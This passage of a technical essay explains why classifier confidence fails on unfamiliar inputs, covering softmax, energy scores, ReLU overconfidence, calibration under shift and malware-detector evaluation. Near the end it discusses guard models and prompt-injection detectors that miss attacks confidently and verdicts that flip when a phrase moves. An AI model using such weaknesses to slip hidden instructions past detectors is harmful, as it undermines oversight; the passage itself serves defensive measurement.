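One way to drop the constraint is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each class: does the input belong to this class or to any of the others? For a neural network, this one-versus-rest approach replaces the softmax with

$$q_k=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-z_k)}$$

Each $q_k$ now depends on its own logit rather than on differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give 0.99995 and 0.88, while −2 and −10 give 0.12 and 0.00005. All the outputs can be low, which amounts to "none of these", and several can be high when the evidence conflicts.

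The sigmoids have to be part of training, because softmax training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. The derivative of the softmax loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These derivatives sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's biases, the constants it adds to the logits. In *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the biases stayed close to their starting values after softmax training, whether they started at 0 in one network or 5 in another. Sigmoid training moved them to the values that theory predicts, as long as the logits' scale was moderate.

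Li and colleagues also tested how well networks trained each way separate known from unknown classes. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sigmoid training gave a higher AUROC in all four comparisons, but by small margins. It rose from 0.842 to 0.858 with six known and four unknown classes of small photos, and from 0.878 to 0.902 with four known and fifty unknown ones.

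Sigmoids can help even when every input belongs to a known class. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) compared sigmoid and softmax networks on photos degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. The sigmoid networks were about as accurate and better calibrated, especially under heavy corruption. But a variant that computed logits from the distance to each class's centre was poor at detecting unknown classes, because misclassified images from known classes got outputs about as low as images from unknown ones. Padhy and colleagues also found it hard to train from scratch on data with very many classes.

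Fitting a separate sigmoid to each class makes no difference for a two-class SVM. "Malicious against the rest" and "benign against the rest" are the same problem with the labels swapped, so the two SVMs share a boundary and their scores have opposite signs. Each example's two Platt targets also sum to one, so the fitted probabilities do too, even without a constraint. To give both classes a low probability, a detector like Drebin would need a separate description of each class, not just a boundary between them.

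With more than two classes, common software makes Platt-scaled probabilities sum to one. The Python library scikit-learn fits a Platt sigmoid for each class against the rest, then divides the results by their sum. Suppose the sigmoids for three malware families give a file 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001. Together, these low values indicate that the file probably belongs to none of the families. After the division, the first family has a probability of 0.91. An operator who wants to detect such files has to read the sigmoids' outputs before the division.

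### A class for everything else

A classifier can also keep the softmax and add an "unknown" class with its own logit, $z_{K+1}$:

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=\frac{\exp(z_{K+1})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}\exp(z_j)}$$

With an extra class for unknown inputs, the probabilities still sum to one, but those of the known classes can all be low together. The extra class is hard to train because the set of unknown classes has no limit, and any sample covers only part of it. If an input is unlike both the known classes and the sampled unknowns, the softmax may still assign it to a known class.

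OpenMax, a method summarized in *COSTARR* (2025), does not need examples of unknown inputs. For each known class, it computes the average internal activations and fits a distribution to how far members of the class can lie from that average. When a new input is unusually far from the averages of its top-ranked classes, OpenMax moves some of their probability to "unknown". Its success depends on unknown inputs lying far from the known classes in the network's internal features.

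### Maximum logit and energy

Two other measures use the logits of an ordinary softmax network before normalization removes their level. The maximum logit is simply $\max_k z_k$. The energy combines all the logits:

$$E=-T\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k/T)$$

Here $T$ is again a temperature, often set to 1. A high maximum logit or a low energy counts as a sign that the input is familiar. Adding $c$ to every logit raises the maximum by $c$ and lowers the energy by $c$, so both measures distinguish logits of 10 and 2 from logits of −2 and −10. Their energies are about −10 and 2. *ETran* (2023) gives the link to confidence when $T=1$:

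$$\ln(\text{confidence})=\max_k z_k+E$$

The shift in one term cancels the shift in the other.

Ordinary classifier training gives no reason for $-E$, the negative energy, to match the logarithm of the input's probability density, which is the information that Bayes' rule cancels. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats the two as equal up to a constant. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) proves that all the logits can shift by the same function of the input, whatever that function is, without changing any class probability. Two networks with identical predictions, and therefore identical softmax losses, can thus rank the same inputs in opposite orders by energy.

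Shifts cause problems only when they vary between inputs, since an operator can offset a constant shift by moving the threshold by the same amount. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits than others even when the input provides no stronger evidence for them, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. NODE-SAFE, a method for graph data described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), instead limits during training how much the sum and size of the logits can vary between inputs.

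In tests, the level of the logits often carries useful information, but not reliably. The table gives the AUROC for Chen and colleagues' classifiers, with all values in a row computed from the same logits.

| Data | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.852 | 0.836 | 0.831 |
| Aircraft | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| ImageNet | 0.846 | 0.899 | 0.901 |

The energy score did better on ImageNet and worse on the birds and aircraft. Which score works best also depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), softmax confidence did best with one network, energy with another and the maximum logit with a third.

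### How much the constraint matters in practice

Shah compared most of these approaches on one task, using a small network that sorts photos of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and healthy leaves. The unknown inputs were photos of cars, textures and flowers. Three of the methods also trained on 1,600 outlier images, unrelated photos that stood in for the unknown. One of the three kept the ordinary softmax and added a penalty,

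$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

for each outlier image. The penalty is smallest when every class has a probability of $1/K$, so the network learns to divide its probability evenly when an image is unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Method | Trained on outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy of the same network | No | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
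| Separate sigmoids | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Softmax with even-split penalty | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy with fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| "Unknown" class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Shah calls the gain from computing the energy of the unchanged network meaningful, but it is at most 0.034, and the result for flowers is slightly worse. Recovering the level of the logits did little here because the network had not been trained to make that level informative. Fine-tuning made it informative by penalizing high energy on leaves and low energy on outliers. Afterwards, an example leaf had an energy of −9.4, and an example flower that the original network had diagnosed with near certainty had an energy of −1.4.

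The softmax with the even-split penalty still produces probabilities that sum to one, yet it improved on the ordinary softmax by 0.39 for cars and 0.41 for flowers. Energy fine-tuning with the same outliers added another 0.07 and 0.13. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the network how to respond to unfamiliar images, which did not require dropping the sum-to-one constraint.

Separate sigmoids also did much better than the ordinary softmax without any outliers. The gain is far larger than in Li and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Shah's softmax network did worse than guessing on two of the three collections. (Shah's text gives the softmax an AUROC of 0.58 on flowers rather than 0.415, but the sigmoids beat both figures.) The results come from one data set and one small network, so the gains may differ in size elsewhere.

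The nearly perfect result for the "unknown" class also calls for caution. None of the test collections contains apple leaves, so a network could do well just by learning to recognize them. A leaf with a new disease would be a harder test, and closer to the problem of new malware that looks like ordinary apps.

Chen and colleagues test on unknown birds and aircraft, which are closer to that harder case. They propose checking whether an input lies near the training examples of its predicted class, and combining this with a measure of how well the input's features fit the known data as a whole. To compare methods fairly, they set each threshold to reject the same share of known images. The table shows how many unknown images each method wrongly accepted, counting only those with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9.

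| Data | Known images rejected | Softmax confidence | Energy | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 33% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 47% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 24% | 85% | 44% | 34% |

Choosing images by their softmax confidence puts softmax at a disadvantage, but it still did better than energy on birds and aircraft. Chen and colleagues' method had the lowest rate on all three data sets. However, accepting only 7% of these unknown aircraft meant rejecting 70% of the known ones.

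## Why neural network scores stay large far from the training data

A softmax gives high confidence only when one logit is well above the others. Neural networks often produce such a gap for inputs unlike anything in their training data, partly because of how common networks extrapolate their logits beyond that data and partly because larger logits keep lowering the training loss. In tests, confidence is still usually lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, although both reasons suggest it should be useless for recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

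### How logits grow along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network computes layers of weighted sums and, between layers, applies the function $\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

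Each hidden unit is either on or off, and passes its weighted sum to the next layer only when it is on. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network takes weighted sums of weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, and each region has one linear formula for each logit.

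Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

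$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for that region. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over any other class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j)$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The confidence

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\left(-\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x-(a_k-a_j)\right)}$$

then tends to 1.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits shows the effect:

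$$z_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\,4-x_1)$$

Scaling the input (2, 1) by an increasing factor $\alpha$ traces a ray. The second unit switches off at $\alpha=2$, and the ray then stays in one region, where $z_1=\alpha$ and $z_2=0$.

| $\alpha$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.622 |
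| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 to 43 decimal places | 0.99995 |

The last column shows why temperature scaling doesn't help. Dividing the logits by 10 only means the input reaches the same confidence ten times as far out. A fitted sigmoid has the same problem, because with any fixed nonzero slope its output still approaches 0 or 1 as the score grows. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, since these inputs have very high confidence. If the leading logit itself grows along the ray, as it does here, the maximum logit and the energy also make the input look more familiar the farther out it is.

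The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights $v_k$ within a region. The small network breaks this condition along some rays. On the ray from the input (1, 2), for example, the first unit is always off and the second switches off at $\alpha=4$, after which both logits are zero and confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they leave open how training could enforce them. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes directions in which two leading classes tie exactly.

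A linear SVM is the simplest case, because one formula applies everywhere and the score grows in magnitude along nearly every ray. However, Drebin's features can only be 0 or 1, so an app's feature vector can't be scaled up.

### When inputs have limits

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because each pixel value must lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and found the smallest scaling factor that raised their networks' confidence to 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images back to the allowed range. These results, presented at a conference in 2019, concern image networks that are small by today's standards.

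| Trained on | Median scaling factor | Confidence still above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| Small photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid inputs, so the pixel limits didn't prevent high confidence. They are also very odd, since at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise end up at full brightness.

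Ordinary images from unrelated collections produced less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photos from its own ten classes, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photos from CIFAR-100. The digit network averaged 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. The averages on unfamiliar images are well below those on familiar ones, but still much too high for images where none of the network's classes can be right.

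### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Neural networks usually learn by minimizing the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. For one training example, let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. With two classes, this is just the difference between the logits. The loss is then

$$\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

In a two-class network, a correct prediction with a logit margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 4 and the confidence to 0.98, and lowers the loss to 0.018, without changing the predicted label. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits always lowers it further on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

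In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) calculated the rate of this growth for linear classifiers whose training classes can be perfectly separated by a plane. The gradient that increases the margin $m$ is roughly $e^{-m}$, so $dm/dt\approx e^{-m}$, which gives $m\approx\ln t$ after $t$ training steps. Ten times as much training therefore adds about 2.3 to the margin. The direction of the weights converges to that of a hard-margin SVM, while their length grows without limit.

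On new data, the same growth makes the network's remaining wrong predictions more confident. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the length of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the larger logits greatly increased the loss from its mistakes.

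In a network without constant terms, growth of this kind enlarges the logits on every input, familiar or not. Multiplying all the weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^L$, so making the weights of a five-layer network 10% larger makes its logits 61% larger. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) tested whether training moves the weights in this direction, using small networks, including a one-layer transformer, trained on tasks such as addition modulo 113. Once the networks got every training example right, their weight updates pointed increasingly in the direction that scales up the logits. For the output layers, the cosine between the update and that direction reached 0.9, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

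Common training settings can stop margins from growing, but only once they are very large. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) trained small transformers on similar arithmetic tasks. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the default settings of the Adam optimizer, margins levelled off at about 18, which corresponds to a confidence within about $10^{-8}$ of 1. Without weight decay, the margins kept growing.

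Image classifiers can reach similar levels. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network evaluated on CIFAR-10, and attributes such values to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes. An accurate classifier should have high confidence on these images because they resemble its training data, but scores between 0.99999 and 1 leave little room to distinguish one input from another.

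Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant $T$, so it can reverse a uniform enlargement of the logits but not growth along a ray, which depends on how far out the input lies. Even when the growth is uniform, the engineer chooses $T$ to suit the old data, where the classifier is more accurate than on the new data.

### Why confidence still falls on many unfamiliar images

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that published AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by softmax confidence mostly lie between 0.75 and 0.99. If confidence carried no information about familiarity, the AUROC would be 0.5. The paper also reports that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. It collects many statements that softmax confidence can't separate familiar from unfamiliar images at all, and many of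 these reappear in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026).

Pearce and colleagues explain the result by looking at the last layer. Write $h$ for the list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers pass to it, and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$. Leaving out the constant term, the logit is

$$z_k=w_k\cdot h=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

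where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights. A class gets a large logit if the features are strong, so that $\lVert h\rVert$ is large, and point in the direction of that class.

Training tends to arrange the classes evenly. In the ideal arrangement, all the weight vectors have the same length and point as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, so with three classes the angle is 120 degrees. The features of each class form a tight cluster around its weight vector. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimizes a regularized version of the log-loss under some simplifying assumptions, and found roughly the same pattern in several trained networks. When there were many classes, related ones such as dog breeds lay closer together.

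Spacing the last layer's weights evenly leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of digit, fixing the last layer's weights in various arrangements in some networks and letting them be learned freely in others. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with evenly spaced or freely learned weights were good at telling pictures of clothing from digits.

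Unfamiliar inputs still have to land in that region, and Pearce and colleagues attribute this to filtering by the earlier layers, which learn to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image contains few of those patterns, so its features tend to be weaker, and the patterns it does contain often appear in unusual combinations. To test this directly, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and fed it more than 100 million random images. The images that received the highest confidence looked like noisy digits. In a separate test, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images, even after extra layers stopped improving accuracy.

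Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula. With weight vectors of length 1 and all the losing classes at the same angle, it gives

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left[-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the predicted class. Suppose there are ten classes and a familiar image has $\lVert h\rVert=10$ and $\cos\theta=1$. Its confidence is 0.9999. An unfamiliar image with $\lVert h\rVert=4$ and $\cos\theta=0.5$ gets 0.56. If scaling up that image raises $\lVert h\rVert$ to 40 without changing the angle, its confidence is again almost exactly 1.

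The formula shows how this account fits with the ReLU theorem. Scaling up an input makes its features stronger, whereas switching to an unrelated kind of image usually makes them weaker. Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence are misleading for this reason. With only two input numbers, a network has little to filter, and the most obvious way to create an unusual input is to magnify an ordinary one.

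Confidence can rank familiar images above unrelated ones well on average and still leave many errors. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six collections of unrelated images. Its confidence had an average AUROC of 0.92, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 50% of the unrelated ones. Pearce and colleagues likewise report only how well confidence ranks familiar and unrelated images, not whether it is calibrated. They warn that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

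### Where the remaining failures come from

A softmax can fail to detect an unfamiliar image even when the image's features are unusual, because they might lie far beyond a training cluster, on the side away from the boundary, where confidence is even higher than for familiar images. Pearce and colleagues call this extrapolation. The features might also coincide with those of a familiar image. When features overlap like this, no measure based on the last layer can tell the two images apart.

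To estimate how much each problem contributes, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, with a density model's estimate of how common a set of features is in the training data. A density model can detect features that lie beyond the clusters, so they attributed its advantage over the softmax to extrapolation and its errors to feature overlap.

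| Trained on | AUROC of the softmax | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

On average, feature overlap did more damage than extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues believe this result goes against common intuition. Feature overlap was the larger problem for the three collections of colour photos, but extrapolation was the larger problem for digits and clothing.

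The split is also approximate. The extrapolation column includes losses caused by overlap between training classes, because ambiguous familiar images rightly get low confidence, which makes them hard to separate from unfamiliar ones. Conversely, if the density model fits poorly, some of the loss from extrapolation appears as feature overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density model extensively to limit this error.

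Feature overlap is the more relevant problem for malware that resembles ordinary apps, such as the app whose new server and API call have zero weight in Drebin's SVM. Making the classifier more cautious far from its training data would not help with this app, because its score isn't unusual.

### Pretrained networks and transformers

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset can reduce feature overlap, because the network learns features its final task doesn't require. Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five tasks, such as recognizing pet breeds or types of tissue in cancer images. With the other four tasks as unfamiliar data, softmax confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.990, and the density model was nearly perfect. Part of the improvement over the earlier networks comes from the choice of images, since a satellite photo is easier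 to tell from a pet photo than one small photo is from another. In an earlier comparison they cite, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data throughout, pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.838.

Pretraining helps less when the unfamiliar classes are close to the known ones. Chen and colleagues' classifiers also relied on a pretrained network, but they often gave unknown birds high confidence.

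The ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to most transformers. They use layer normalization, which rescales a list of features to a standard size, so their logits are not linear within regions. If normalization comes just before the last layer, the weights of these two layers set an upper limit on the logits, however extreme the input. That limit may still be high enough to allow a confidence close to 1.

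The limited evidence on transformers is consistent with the filtering account. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measured how far a network's list of probabilities lies from the average list for correct predictions of each class. The probabilities for unfamiliar images tended to lie farther away, both in a convolutional network trained on digits and in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, so they carried some information about whether an image was familiar.

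### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Hein and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by adding one noise image to the training data for each real image and penalizing high confidence on the noise images. Their stronger version searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident and applies the penalty there. The search takes 40 steps per noise image, which by a rough count multiplies the computation by 40. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with average confidence in every row except the first.

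| | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on familiar photos | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Familiar photos | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both versions considerably reduced confidence on house numbers but barely changed it on CIFAR-100 photos, which look more like the training data. With the stronger version, inputs also had to be scaled up more to reach high confidence, and the median factor for the CIFAR-10 network rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The factor remained finite, as the theorem implies, because the network still used ReLUs.

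Accuracy hardly fell in these experiments, but a later comparison found a clear drop. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 error rate of 5.8% for ordinary training, 8.6% with noise and 6.9% with worst-case noise. Training on real but unrelated photos gave 6.8%, and the paper's own method, which generates artificial unfamiliar inputs, gave 7.5%. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since two versions of a method called CCU, which adds an explicit model of where the training data lie, had error rates of 5.6% and 5.9%.

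Wei and colleagues instead remove the reward for larger logits by scaling each logit vector to a fixed length during training. The network can then lower its loss only by changing the vector's direction so that the correct class stands out more. This method requires no outlier images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unrelated images accepted fell from 50% to 16% for CIFAR-10, and from 80% to 58% for CIFAR-100. Uniformly shrinking a finished network's logits would rarely change the ranking of images this much, so the new loss probably also changed which features the network learned.

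The method makes the network less confident on familiar images too. In one example, confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.14 on an unfamiliar image and from 1.0 to 0.66 on a familiar one. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and that calibration on familiar data was better after they applied temperature scaling to both methods. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) warns that a fixed length may still leave the network overconfident on images with ambiguous content or labels, because training still pushes their logits towards the given label.

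### Layers based on distance

Changing the form of the logits can guarantee low confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, which compute

$$z_k(x)=\sum_l \beta_{kl}\,\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2\right)$$

Here the $x_l$ are the training examples, the $\beta_{kl}$ are learned weights, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every training example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about $1/K$.

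The theorem also specifies how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $c$ be the largest such total. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{c}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma=1$ and $c=10$, any input more than 2.5 units from every training example gets probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Hein and colleagues describe achieving a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

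Some later methods instead measure distance between a network's internal features. DUQ replaces the softmax with distances to each class's centre, and DDU keeps the softmax but fits a density model to the features. The table gives AUROC values that Pearce and colleagues collected from a 2021 study, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so it takes several times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

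| Unfamiliar data | Softmax | DUQ | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.930 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.918 | 0.914 |

DDU improved on the softmax in both tests, while DUQ did slightly better than the softmax on house numbers and worse on the more similar photos. Distance between features can only help if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Both methods therefore constrain those layers during training, so that different inputs are less likely to have the same features.

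## How confidence and error part ways in measurements under shift

Operators use a classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy, decide which predictions to accept, label new training data and detect drift. Shift can make confidence unreliable for one of these uses but not another, because estimating accuracy depends on calibration, while deciding which predictions to accept depends mostly on ranking.

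### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy if the model stays calibrated under the shift. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration fitted on clean images got worse as test images became more corrupted. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this happened even where accuracy partly held up. It also cites a later finding by Guillory and colleagues that accuracy estimates based on confidence get worse under natural shifts too.

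Results on artificially corrupted images don't always hold for natural shifts. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), methods that train on heavily altered images, such as AugMix, did well on corrupted photos but poorly on WILDS, a collection of real shifts. The paper's own training method had an ECE of only 0.024 on WILDS tissue images from a new hospital, so shift doesn't always cause large miscalibration.

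Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on images from other scanners, places or populations. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and after comparing model sizes, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining. But on five of the eight tasks, classifiers that were better calibrated under shift tended to be worse calibrated on images like those used in training.

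Suppose a network is right on 95% of familiar images and 75% of shifted ones, with average confidence of 0.95 and 0.88 respectively. A single temperature high enough to lower confidence on the shifted images to 0.75 would also lower it on the familiar images, where it already matched accuracy.

Similar problems appear in guard models, language models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that most of them write their verdict as text and don't directly give a probability for each class. Researchers therefore compute these probabilities, usually with a softmax over the logits of the possible verdict words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.138 for the guard model Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own model, which compares how well the labels "safe"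 and "unsafe" each explain the text. In their example prompts, ordinary guard models became very confident as soon as a phrase like "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On 13 data sets held out from training, the lowest average ECE was 0.206. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence could therefore be off by up to 21 percentage points.

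A low ECE can still hide the errors that matter most. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or message that a language model will read. In one test, 60 documents contained harmful instructions and 778 were harmless. One detector had an ECE of 0.062 over all the documents, which looks acceptable. On the attacks alone, its stated probability of an attack was on average 0.907 too low. The two figures are consistent, because attacks made up only 7.2% of the documents:

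$$\frac{60}{838}\times 0.907 \approx 0.065$$

Attacks can cause almost all of a detector's error, but that error can still look small when averaged over attacks and harmless documents together. As attacks get rarer, their contribution to this average shrinks towards zero, however confidently the detector misses them.

Biswas also calls 0.907 a calibration error, but it covers only documents already known to be attacks, so it isn't one in the usual sense. A detector that gave every document a probability of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this collection, yet it would do even worse on that measure, at 0.928. An operator needs to know what share of the documents marked safe are attacks. If the detector gave a probability near 0 to 54 of the 60 attacks and to all the harmless documents, that share would be 6.5%. With the same miss rate, it would be 47% if half of all documents were attacks.

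### Accepting predictions above a threshold

For selective classification, the useful measurement is how the error rate changes as an operator accepts more predictions. Sort $N$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $e_{(i)}$ be 1 if the $i$-th one is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the operator accepts the first $k$, the acceptance rate is $a=k/N$ and the error rate among the accepted predictions is

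$$r(a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)}$$

Plotting $r(a)$ against $a$ gives the risk curve. Suppose a detector makes 80 errors in 1,000 predictions, and 10 of them are among its 500 most confident. The risk is then 2% at an acceptance rate of one half and 8% when the operator accepts everything. The curve would stay at zero until the operator had accepted all 920 correct predictions if the ranking were perfect, and would be roughly flat at 8% if the ranking were useless.

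The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. An error among the most confident predictions raises the curve at almost every acceptance rate, so such errors count heavily. But a classifier that makes fewer errors also has a smaller area, whatever its ranking. Subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would have gives the excess area, which is zero for a perfect ranking. With an overall error rate $e$, a useless ranking has an excess area of about

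$$-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

or 0.077 for an error rate of 8%.

Herzog and colleagues use this measure in AURORA, their framework for testing malware classifiers over time. Their main data set is Hypercube, in which about one app in ten is malicious. Each classifier starts with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. Every month it labels the new apps, then updates on the true labels of the 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps it labelled with the least confidence. Herzog and colleagues ran every configuration with five random seeds. Because the classifiers kept learning, the results give little evidence of how fast a frozen classifier's ranking would decay.

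The table gives results for 200 labels a month. DeepDrebin uses Drebin's features in a plain neural network with two hidden layers. DRMD is a network trained by reinforcement learning. HCC and CADE train a network to place similar apps close together, and CADE then treats an app as doubtful if its distance from every class centre is unusual. "Errors found" is the share of a month's errors that fall among the 200 least certain apps. Choosing 200 apps at random would find 5.8% of the errors on average.

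| Classifier and ranking measure | F1 | Excess area × 100 | Errors found | F1 after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax confidence | 35.4% | 4.69 | 19.0% | 31.1% |
| Drebin's SVM, distance from boundary | 28.7% | 5.43 | 18.1% | 22.8% |
| DRMD, gap between logits | 40.2% | 5.53 | 18.6% | 39.6% |
| HCC, gap between logits | 35.3% | 5.95 | 18.2% | 29.5% |
| CADE, distance from class centres | 34.4% | 7.77 | 11.2% | 37.0% |

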